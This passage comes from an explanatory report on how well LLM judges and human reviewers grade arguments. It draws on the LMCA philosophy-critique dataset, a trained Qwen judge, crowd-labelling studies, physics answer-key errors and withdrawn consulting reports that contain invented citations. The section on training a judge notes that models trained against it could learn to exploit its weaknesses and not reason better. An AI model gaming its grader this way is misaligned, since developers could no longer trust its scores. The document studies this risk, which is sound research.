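The figures for research papers are probably out of date as well. Dycke and Gurevych's reviewers ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and the best model in *FLAWS* dates from August 2025. Current models would very likely find more than 39% of the errors in *FLAWS*, but only a new test would show how many more they would find and how many false alarms they would raise.

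Newer models may not have closed the gap on proofs. In *Trojan-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a lower kappa than the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in both settings. GPT-5.5, which is newer than any GPT model in that test, still passed invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Mathematicians can increasingly avoid the problem with machine-checked proofs, in which a program verifies every step, but an argument in ordinary prose is harder to translate into a formal language. Xie and colleagues decided against translating the Model Spec because formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must".

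A three-page memo is closer in size to a set of 30 or 40 claims than to a research paper. A strong current model would probably find the direct contradiction between pages one and three if prompted to look for contradictions and quote both sentences. The £50,000 scheme is harder to catch because the grader has to notice that the same two words refer to different plans, which none of these benchmarks was designed to test.

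## Grading arguments that have no answer key

A town's records can show whether it ran a trial, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is valid. Philosophy, decision theory and AI strategy have many questions that nobody can settle this way. Experts have argued for centuries about whether the right action is always the one with the best consequences. Even the speed-limit memo depends on such a question, because it has to assume how much delay to drivers one avoided death would justify. A developer can't give a judge the correct answer to these questions, because any answer would be one side's view.

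Experts can agree that an argument fails even when the question it addresses has no answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test for automated graders in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on it by debating arguments.

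In one of their examples, Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare. Bob objects that the theory fails when the amounts of welfare are infinite. The objection is sensible if Alice hasn't addressed it, but nearly irrelevant if she has said the theory is only meant for finite cases. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism could agree on both verdicts.

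### What the experts rate

The dataset is now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Each item pairs a position, a text that makes a claim or argues for one, with a critique that tries to refute it. Experts rate the critique, so they don't have to decide whether the position is true.

The September 2025 version had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and many of the positions came from books, blogs and students' philosophy coursework. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 1,461 critiques, 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. Rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so at ten minutes each, all the ratings would have taken more than 350 hours.

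The experts give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can work out what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the critique contributes nothing.
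- **Single issue:** whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

Strength multiplied by centrality measures how far a critique refutes the position as a whole. In the rubric's example, the position is that AI agents with perfect memory are potentially dangerous. The critique is that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, with a harmless agent that remembers a lot as a counterexample. This may well refute the claim that such agents are always dangerous, but the position doesn't include that claim. If the critique scored 0.8 for strength and 0.05 for centrality, it would refute only 4% of the position. It also contains a hallucinated premise, because it misstates the position.

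The overall score starts from this product, and the expert then adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors. A critique can be true and still score poorly. For example, one position lists several advantages of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, including that voters don't need to vote strategically. A critique shows that they sometimes do. Four experts rated its correctness at 0.96 or higher but gave it overall scores of only 0.27 to 0.35, partly because it attacked just one of the advantages.

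### An "ought" in the wrong premise

Another position is about the is-ought gap, the principle that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. The position claims to bridge the gap with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and under this position both premises are factual. The first is about what someone believes, and the second is about whether those beliefs are true.

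According to one critique, the argument fails to bridge the is-ought gap because premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word appears there only in a report of Aunt Dahlia's belief. Someone who thinks there are no moral duties could accept premise 1, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts could accept that Aunt Dahlia does. Premise 1 is therefore factual, and the critique misdescribes it.

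A better critique is that the argument's moral premise is premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are true, so people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Someone who accepts premise 1 but thinks there are no moral duties therefore has to reject premise 2.

Three experts rated both critiques:

| Rating | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
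|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0.9. Its reply shows how it got there:

1. It summarized the position accurately and noted that premise 1 describes what someone believes.
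2. It gave the critique 1 for centrality, as the experts did, because the position would collapse if premise 1 contained a moral claim.
3. It acknowledged that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive" but said that it "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". It gave the critique 0.9 for strength.
4. It called the critique's statement about premise 1 true and gave it 1 for correctness.
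5. It concluded that the critique was "focused, devastating" and nearly refuted the position.

In the third step, Opus 4 repeated the critique's mistake by treating Aunt Dahlia's belief as something that premise 1 asserts, even though it had already stated the fact that defeats the critique. It also didn't check whether the "ought" might come in through premise 2.

The whole position is only a few lines long, so nothing was missing from the prompt. A stricter pass mark wouldn't have helped either, because Opus 4 endorsed the error. The example also shows why a rubric shouldn't simply average its criteria. The critique of premise 1 is clear, central, focused and free of dead weight. If an expert gave it 1 on each of those four criteria, counting the absence of dead weight as 1, and 0 for strength and correctness, it would still average 0.67 across the six separate criteria.

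Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset. They still consider it typical of how models fail, because the model reached a wrong conclusion after little thinking. Adding rated examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

### Measuring error without an answer key

Small differences between expert ratings don't mean much, since nobody can say exactly why a critique deserves 0.45 and not 0.43. One of the dataset's two main measures, the weighted pairwise ranking error, therefore looks at whether the grader ranks critiques in the same order as the expert and counts large reversals more heavily. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the grader's loss is:

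- 0 if it prefers the same critique as the expert
- the difference between the expert's two overall ratings if it prefers the other critique
- half that difference if it gives both critiques the same score.

The loss is averaged over the pairs for each position and then over all positions.

Suppose a position has three critiques. The first two are the critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which one expert rated 1 and 0. The third is invented, and the same expert rates it 0.3. A hypothetical grader gives the three critiques 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, in that order.

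| Pair | Expert's ratings | Grader's scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 2 critique and premise 1 critique | 1 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.9 | 0 |
| Premise 2 critique and invented critique | 1 and 0.3 | 0.95 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Invented critique and premise 1 critique | 0.3 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.3 |

The grader's error is 0.3 / 3, or 0.1. Random guessing would get each pair wrong half the time, for an average error of (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 2 / 3, or about 0.33. The grader does much better than chance even though it gave 0.9 to a worthless critique. This measure is useful for picking the best of several critiques, but it can hide the errors that matter when a pipeline passes everything above a fixed score.

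The second measure, the score error, directly compares the grader's ratings with the expert's. Half of it is the difference between their overall scores. The other half usually combines the differences on the other criteria, with the most weight on the product of strength and centrality.

### Results from 2025

The table shows both errors for some of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025. Lower is better.

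| Grader | Ranking error | Score error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | – |

GPT-5's ranking error was less than half that of random guessing, while the weakest models did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally ranked critiques better, but their scores weren't always closer to the experts'. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques better than Gemini 2.0 Flash but had a larger score error.

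Many models were poorly calibrated. Only a few of the leading models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a grader that gave every critique the average expert rating, which was a little over 0.3. Mean squared error gives extra weight to large mistakes, so a model that often gives confident scores can have a higher error than a constant guess even if its scores contain some information about which critiques are better.

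Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference to ranking error. The error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4, both small changes relative to the margins of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Every model already had instructions to think step by step, so the comparison measures only the effect of further reasoning.

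### How closely the experts agree

These errors mean little unless experts agree with each other more than the models agree with the experts. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, rated the same 209 critiques. On these, the score error between them was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other experts also came closer to Emery Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 did.

The team tested agreement more thoroughly on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all the critiques and two others rated some. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings, and were told to change a rating only in response to a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. The experts' first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169. The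 comparison favours the experts somewhat, because their final ratings are part of the average.

Most large disagreements arose because the experts had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. Discussion resolved nearly all of them, but three remained large. In one, the position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that if one person was born without legs and another had their legs removed by their government at birth, it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and three others gave it 0.70 to 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison is, which rereading the text could not settle.

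Another lasting disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this right into account.

On the other hand, the experts closely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. The dataset depends on this kind of agreement, but a different group might agree less, as experts in some other fields do. Four of the six raters are also authors of the dataset, and Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the newer version. A high score on LMCA therefore means that a judge's ratings match those of a small group, and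 of Cooper in particular.

### Scores in August 2026

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index, with two other tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the index with Anthropic. Scores range from 0, the level of random guessing, to 100.

The index scores LMCA differently from the 2025 paper. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is a correlation of about 0.85, because expert ratings contain noise that even a perfect judge couldn't predict. If each rating were the critique's true quality plus random error, a ceiling of 0.85 would mean that quality accounted for about 72% of the variation in ratings (0.85 squared) and noise for the rest.

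The other two tests each make up 20% of the index:

- **ACCoRD** checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The index uses 567 such constraints that people have checked. No answer key is needed, but a model can be consistent and wrong.
- **DTBench** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone has accurately predicted the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with a near copy of itself. These questions do have correct answers. Epoch AI notes that random guessing gets 40% of them right, and that the score leaves out questions about contested attitudes, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem, a famous puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted.

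A judge that reached the ceiling of 85 on LMCA and got perfect scores on the other two tests would score 91 overall (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points to that total, so its LMCA score was at least about 56, which means its correlation with the experts was at least about 0.56. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores were still well below the ceiling.

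The gap may not last. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027. DTBench scores are already near the ceiling, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 came out after the August results, so the best current judge is probably somewhat better than those results indicate.

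Neither correlation nor the ranking error measures how generous a judge is overall, so a judge whose correlation reaches the ceiling could still be too lenient. Before using such a judge with a pass mark, a developer should compare its scores with expert ratings and adjust the judge's scores to match.

In LMCA, the grader also rates an objection it is given, while a judge reviewing a new argument has to come up with the objection itself. To test how well a model comes up with objections, Cooper and colleagues have it write a new critique of a position. Another model then rates the critique after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques of that position. They say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index.

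### Training a judge on expert ratings

The expert ratings can also be used to improve a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. The trained judge gives a score without writing any reasoning:

1. The prompt asks for a single digit from 0 to 9.
2. A program reads the probability that the model assigns to each digit and calculates the average. If the model gives 8 a probability of 70% and 9 a probability of 30%, the score is 8.3.
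3. During training, the model learns to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating.

If training rewarded only the right average, the model could produce a rating of 4.5 by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The bell curve prevents this. It also penalizes near misses less than large errors, which makes sense when the expert ratings are themselves uncertain. The method uses only the ratings, so experts don't have to write out their reasoning.

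The team split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The trained judge beat the original model on the test set every time and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. These runs were probably too short. On one split, the usual three passes through the data reduced the original model's ranking error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve passes reduced it to 0.053.

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. The table shows results on one test set for critiques the expert rated 0.1 or lower, with scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

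| Who wrote the critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the judge gave top scores to worthless critiques almost three times as often when a model had written them, possibly because it treated fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality.

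The dataset was also built to include difficult cases. The LMCA team had language models write many critiques and had its best automated judges rate them. It then added critiques on which the judges disagreed and some that they rated highly, in some cases wrongly. The worthless model-written critiques in LMCA are therefore more likely than most to fool a judge.

This effect could be large. Suppose models write 1,000 worthless critiques and a judge overrates 50 of them (5%). If the team adds 40 of those 50 to the dataset but only 100 of the other 950, the judge will overrate 40 of the 140 in the dataset (29%). The real effect was probably smaller, since nobody chose the critiques to fool this Qwen model. But the 29% figure still doesn't measure the rate at which the judge would overrate worthless critiques in ordinary use.

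The two zeros after training may not show that the judge improved. A judge that never gave any critique 0.9 would produce the same zeros, and training on a bell curve discourages extreme scores. The lower ranking error is better evidence of improvement, because a judge can't reduce it by lowering every score equally.

The team rewrote the test critiques in different words to check whether the judge had only learned to recognise a writing style. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model, so it hadn't just memorised phrases. The original model's ratings hardly changed with the wording, which suggests that its high ratings of weak critiques didn't depend on particular phrases. Results were less consistent when the critiques were translated into Mandarin, and the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five splits. Longer training seemed to help, reducing the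 error on one split's translations from 0.098 to 0.055.

Paraphrasing a critique would leave some superficial clues, such as its length or how confident it sounds. According to the 2025 paper, model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the experts are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by guessing who wrote a critique. A harder test would pair strong model-written critiques with weak expert-written ones of the same length.

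The team hopes to use judges like this one to train models to write better arguments, which could help with AI safety research. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) opposes that goal, arguing that current AI systems are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

The team expects a more immediate problem, that models would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. The zeros in the table do little to rule this out, because finding no overrated critiques among 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even at a rate of 1%, a model that wrote 100 worthless critiques and kept the highest-scoring one would have a 63% chance of fooling the judge, if the judge's errors were independent. Training would then reward whatever had fooled the judge, and the model would do it more often.

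## How reliable are the human reviewers?

The experts who rated the philosophical critiques spent seven or eight hours discussing 52 of them. Few human evaluations are that thorough, yet most of the error rates in the earlier comparisons were calculated on the assumption that the human labels were correct. The reliability of those rates depends on who the reviewers were and how they did the labeling.

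"Human evaluation" can refer to three different procedures. A developer can hire crowd workers online, usually without any training in the subject, to label short items. It can also pay one expert to read each output, or have several experts judge each output separately and then discuss their differences.

Crowd workers rarely review arguments carefully, because they lack the knowledge, the time or both to check the premises and steps. A single expert reviews an argument carefully only if they look things up, so a traffic engineer who skims the speed-limit memo hasn't reviewed it carefully. Several experts who each check the argument and then compare notes are the most reliable, but discussion won't expose the invented trial if none of them tried to find it.

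A second reader helps because one careful reader can miss a lot. Of the two people who labelled conversations with the food-ordering chatbot, one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. They had 8 in common, so the reader who found 9 missed 7 that the other caught. Together they found 16 defective conversations. If they missed defects independently, the total was about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17. It would be higher if some defects are hard for anyone to notice.

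### Crowd workers and poor summaries

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crowd workers or LLM judges could replace experts at finding bad text. The study used a public collection of machine-written news summaries. Three developers of summarization systems and four crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The team treated the developers' average as correct and called a summary unacceptable on a criterion if it scored 3 or lower. The LLM judges rated the same summaries using a prompt that contained the article and the same criteria.

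The table shows how well the crowd workers and GPT-4 found the unacceptable summaries.

| Criterion | Unacceptable summaries | Crowd workers: recall | Crowd workers: precision | GPT-4: recall | GPT-4: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 22% | 46% | 48% | 79% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 17% | 8% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 30% | 9% | 43% | 52% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 17% | 24% | 69% | 44% |

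Consistency with the article is the criterion closest to hallucinated premises. Of the summaries that the crowd workers flagged as inconsistent, the developers rated only 8% as inconsistent, slightly less than if the summaries had been picked at random. The crowd workers' balanced accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.54 on all four criteria, which is about chance, while GPT-4's was between 0.70 and 0.84. Most of the other LLM judges also had a higher overall F1 than the crowd workers, though a Mistral model did worse on two criteria.

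These results are good evidence against using crowd workers as the standard for evaluating a model judge. They don't show that GPT-4 could replace the developers, since it missed 29% of the summaries they found inconsistent and about half of those they found incoherent. The developers also made mistakes, so some of the models' apparent false alarms were correct. Li and colleagues found summaries with spelling errors that the models had flagged but the developers had accepted as fluent.

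### Disagreement about where an error is

Some studies ask people to mark the exact passage that contains an error. This gives a developer more to work with than a score, but it also makes people appear to agree much less. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied hotel highlights, one-line selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description. They hired 124 crowd workers to mark any passage in a highlight that the description didn't support and label it incorrect, misleading or impossible to check.

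Two groups of workers marked the same highlights. For hotels with longer descriptions, the F1 between the groups was 0.34 when any overlap between marked passages counted as agreement, and 0.20 when the groups also had to choose the same type of error. For shorter descriptions, the figures were 0.28 and 0.11.

Part of this disagreement comes from how it is measured. Suppose the memo contains the sentence "A trial of the lower limit in the next town cut road deaths by 40%", and two reviewers both know the trial is invented. One marks all 15 words, and the other only the last five. If F1 counts shared words, it is 2 × 5 / (15 + 5), or 0.5, even though they found the same error. If one calls the claim incorrect and the other calls it impossible to check, the strict score is 0.

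Contradictions cause a bigger problem because each one involves two passages. One reviewer might mark the sentence about the trial on page one, and the other might mark the word "pioneer" on page three. Their marks wouldn't overlap, even though the two would agree fully if they graded the memo only as pass or fail. F1 also doesn't count unmarked text as agreement, and both reviewers leave most of the memo unmarked.

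The hotel labels were poor for other reasons too. Each worker's batch included two easy items as attention checks. In one, the highlight described views across the Hudson River to New Jersey from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, although Schmidtová and colleagues had run three pilot studies and paid a bonus for passing. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported.

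On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with each human group about as well as the groups agreed with each other, but the labels are so noisy that this isn't evidence that GPT-4o was a good judge. The experts' checks are more informative. The team concluded that crowd workers aren't suitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgments.

### Annotators who settled their differences

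Reviewers can agree almost perfectly after discussion and still give the wrong labels. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tutor that helps people recognise fallacies in US presidential debates. The researchers wanted an LLM judge, QwQ-32B, to decide whether a tutor had made certain mistakes, such as giving in to a student's bad argument or never challenging it.

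Three experienced text annotators labelled 100 simulated dialogues of ten rounds each. They agreed on more than 97% of the labels after resolving their conflicts. Measured against these labels on 30 dialogues per criterion, the automated judge's F1 averaged more than 73%.

Shi and colleagues then rechecked the human labels because they noticed that people found the task hard. The texts ran to about 700 words and contained complex arguments. After the recheck, they put the judge's accuracy at 80% or more on every criterion.

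The 97% shows that the three annotators could settle on a label, but not how often each would have spotted a problem alone or whether the label was right. The recheck is also weak evidence. Comparing the two results doesn't show how many labels were wrong, because one is F1 and the other is accuracy, and a recheck can favour the judge if the people doing it know the judge's verdicts. But the speed-limit memo is probably longer than 700 words, so a developer who labels similar memos should expect the same difficulty.

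### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also make mistakes in their own field. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists in each area. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. The team turned every answer into numbers that a model could not easily guess, partly to avoid relying on an LLM judge to compare formulas.

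OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several of the problems because of the experts' mistakes. When the team consulted the specialists, they found "subtle errors in the original solutions". After the corrections, Astra's answers to these problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

The recheck began with answers that differed from the key, so it would have missed any mistake that Astra and an expert both made. Such shared mistakes are unlikely when the answer is hard to guess, but they could still happen because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

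Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined six established benchmarks and decided whether each apparent failure was the fault of the model, the automated grader, or the question and its answer key. On the three benchmarks that drew on published exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt and blamed the model for only four.

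Many of the other 148 were grading errors. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the equivalent form √6P/18. On one undergraduate physics benchmark, however, 18 of the 22 apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys, human errors that careful review should catch.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, rose from 47% to 79%. Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of the 202 questions as flawed, which could account for the whole rise. If the model had failed all 86, removing them would have raised its score to about 82% without any new correct answers. The low original score was still misleading, because it is unfair to mark a model wrong on a question that has no defensible answer.

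Mistakes are easier to find in physics problems, because an expert can redo the calculation. If a strong automated judge and an expert disagree about a policy argument, no comparable check can settle which is right.

### Invented citations in a KPMG report

Human review can also fail because nobody does it. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. GPTZero's June 2026 investigation, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, examined the report's 45 citations. Only five accurately pointed to a real source, 28 had altered titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

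GPTZero also compared the report's claims with the 33 sources it could identify. It rated 12 claims as supported, 7 partly supported and 14 unsupported. For example, the report described a Japanese railway company using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but the cited press release dates from 2019 and doesn't mention AI. A reviewer who only confirmed that the press release exists would have missed this hallucinated premise.

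GPTZero sells a tool for checking citations, so it has an interest in finding errors, but others confirmed some of the errors it found in KPMG's report. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Transport for London and two other organisations told the Financial Times that the report had misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and said it expects its staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources".

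GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations but hasn't established this. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is also unconfirmed. The case therefore can't show how often careful reviewers miss invented premises, though it does show that a policy of human oversight and a large firm's name on the cover are poor evidence that anyone has read the sources.

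Another withdrawn report contained both of the faults in the speed-limit memo. AB magazine, a publication for accountants, describes a report on loyalty schemes from EY Canada in which, by one investigation's count, up to 60% of the references were hallucinated. The report's summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which 30% to 50% was unused. A few pages later, the report valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion, a contradiction that a reader could have found without opening any sources.

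Qualified reviewers can miss invented citations too. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found hundreds of them in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where each paper had three or more reviewers. Those reviewers presumably read for methods and results and trusted the references. Under the definition used here, even an expert who does that hasn't carefully reviewed the premises.

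### Reviewing with an AI critic

People might find more errors if an AI system pointed out possible problems for them to check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI ran an influential early test of this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on faults in computer code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience reviewed the same code, typically spending 50 minutes on each example.

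CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did alone, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial complaints. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, their reviews covered more of the serious problems than their unaided reviews did, and contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. However, the contractors mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they did more to remove false alarms than to find problems it had missed.

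McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that one reviewer had already rated "flawless". People then used its critiques to recheck the answers it had flagged, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer did so in only 6% of cases. The gap probably overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only flagged answers. Some reviewers may also have believed false complaints.

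In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from AI answers. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI checker with a search engine. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI checker.

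The team then gave workers different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. Workers who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they did no worse than unaided workers. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

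Combining AI and human verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, better than people or the AI alone. This method accepted the AI's confident verdicts and decided the remaining cases by majority vote among workers who had seen the evidence. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

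Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found smaller gains on a wider range of questions, including graduate-level science and the detection of deception. On the items where GPT-5 mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% that the model scored alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but the 5.3-point rise where they were wrong was not statistically significant. People mostly adopted good suggestions and did not get much better at rejecting bad ones.

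Those participants were crowd workers, but experts can struggle with the same task. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an LLM judge's assessments of teaching videos, with planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. They caught more of the errors that added something absent from the video (51%) than of those that left something out (40%).

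For the memo, these results suggest showing a reviewer the accident records that a judge has found, but withholding the judge's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. They also suggest that a reviewer who works only from the judge's list of complaints will tend to miss whatever the judge missed.

### What "ground truth" means for a human label

Researchers compare a grader's output with labels they call "ground truth". Labels written by people record what those people concluded with the sources and time they had. If the people missed some errors, the comparison can rank graders in the wrong order.

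Suppose 100 of 1,000 memos are flawed, and the reviewers find 80 of them and raise no false alarms. One grader flags all 100 flawed memos and nothing else. Another flags exactly the 80 that the reviewers found.

| Grader | Recall against the labels | Precision against the labels | True recall | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all 100 flawed memos | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags the reviewers' 80 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

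When graders are scored against the labels, the perfect grader appears to raise 20 false alarms, and the grader that shares the reviewers' blind spots appears perfect. This matters more as graders improve, because a larger share of their disagreements with people will be the people's mistakes. Disagreement between experts makes the comparison even less reliable, as shown by the 0.85 ceiling for philosophical critiques and the kappa of 0.76 between the two experts who graded the olympiad proofs.

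Labels are most trustworthy when someone else can check the evidence for them. The label "This trial never took place" is stronger if the reviewer cites the council minutes they searched, because a sceptic can read the same minutes. A reviewer who writes "This trial wouldn't justify the new limit even if it were real" has no such record to cite. The best available label for that claim is the verdict of several experts who have compared their reasons, with a note of any remaining disagreement.

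Rechecking the cases where a strong grader disagrees with the labels is an efficient way to find bad labels, as the physicists showed. But they mostly rechecked answers marked wrong, which reveals good answers that had been wrongly failed. A developer worried about missing flawed memos also needs to recheck some of the memos that both the reviewers and the grader passed.

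## How far do better checking methods close the gap?

Few developers can afford to have several experts discuss every output, so researchers also try to improve the automated grader. Giving the grader the source, training it and adding more graders all help to some extent. Five other methods add structure to the check, ranging from a list of criteria written for one task to a proof in a formal language.

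More structure makes faulty reasoning easier to find but helps much less with invented premises. For example, wording the claim about the next town's trial more precisely still doesn't show whether the trial took place. The table gives the likely result of each method on the speed-limit memo. These are predictions based on how the methods work, since none of the studies below tested policy memos.

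| Method | What the grader compares | Invented trial | Contradiction between pages one and three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific rubric | The memo with written criteria | Found only if the judge has the records | Found if a criterion covers it and the judge notices |
| Single-claim checking | Each claim with a source | Found if the source covers the next town | Often missed |
| Resampling | The memo with other outputs from the same model | Found only if the details vary | Mostly missed |
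| Pseudo-formalisation | Each step with its stated premises | Missed | Missed unless one step uses both claims |
| Machine-checked proof | Each step with the rules of logic | Missed | Found only if someone tests the premises for consistency |

### Rubrics written for one task

The memo's original rubric gave points for clarity, relevance, coherence and use of evidence, criteria that would suit almost any memo. A task-specific rubric lists what a particular answer has to get right. For the memo, an expert might require evidence from comparable roads and an estimate of the delay to drivers. The judge checks the text against each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

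*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of studies of automated grading in law, concluded that task-specific rubrics bring an automated judge's grades closer to people's more than any other design choice. In one of these studies, GPT-5 graded 205 students' answers to four US law-school exams. Its correlation with the professors' grades ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and from 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. As with the philosophical critiques, these correlations don't show whether the judge was too generous overall.

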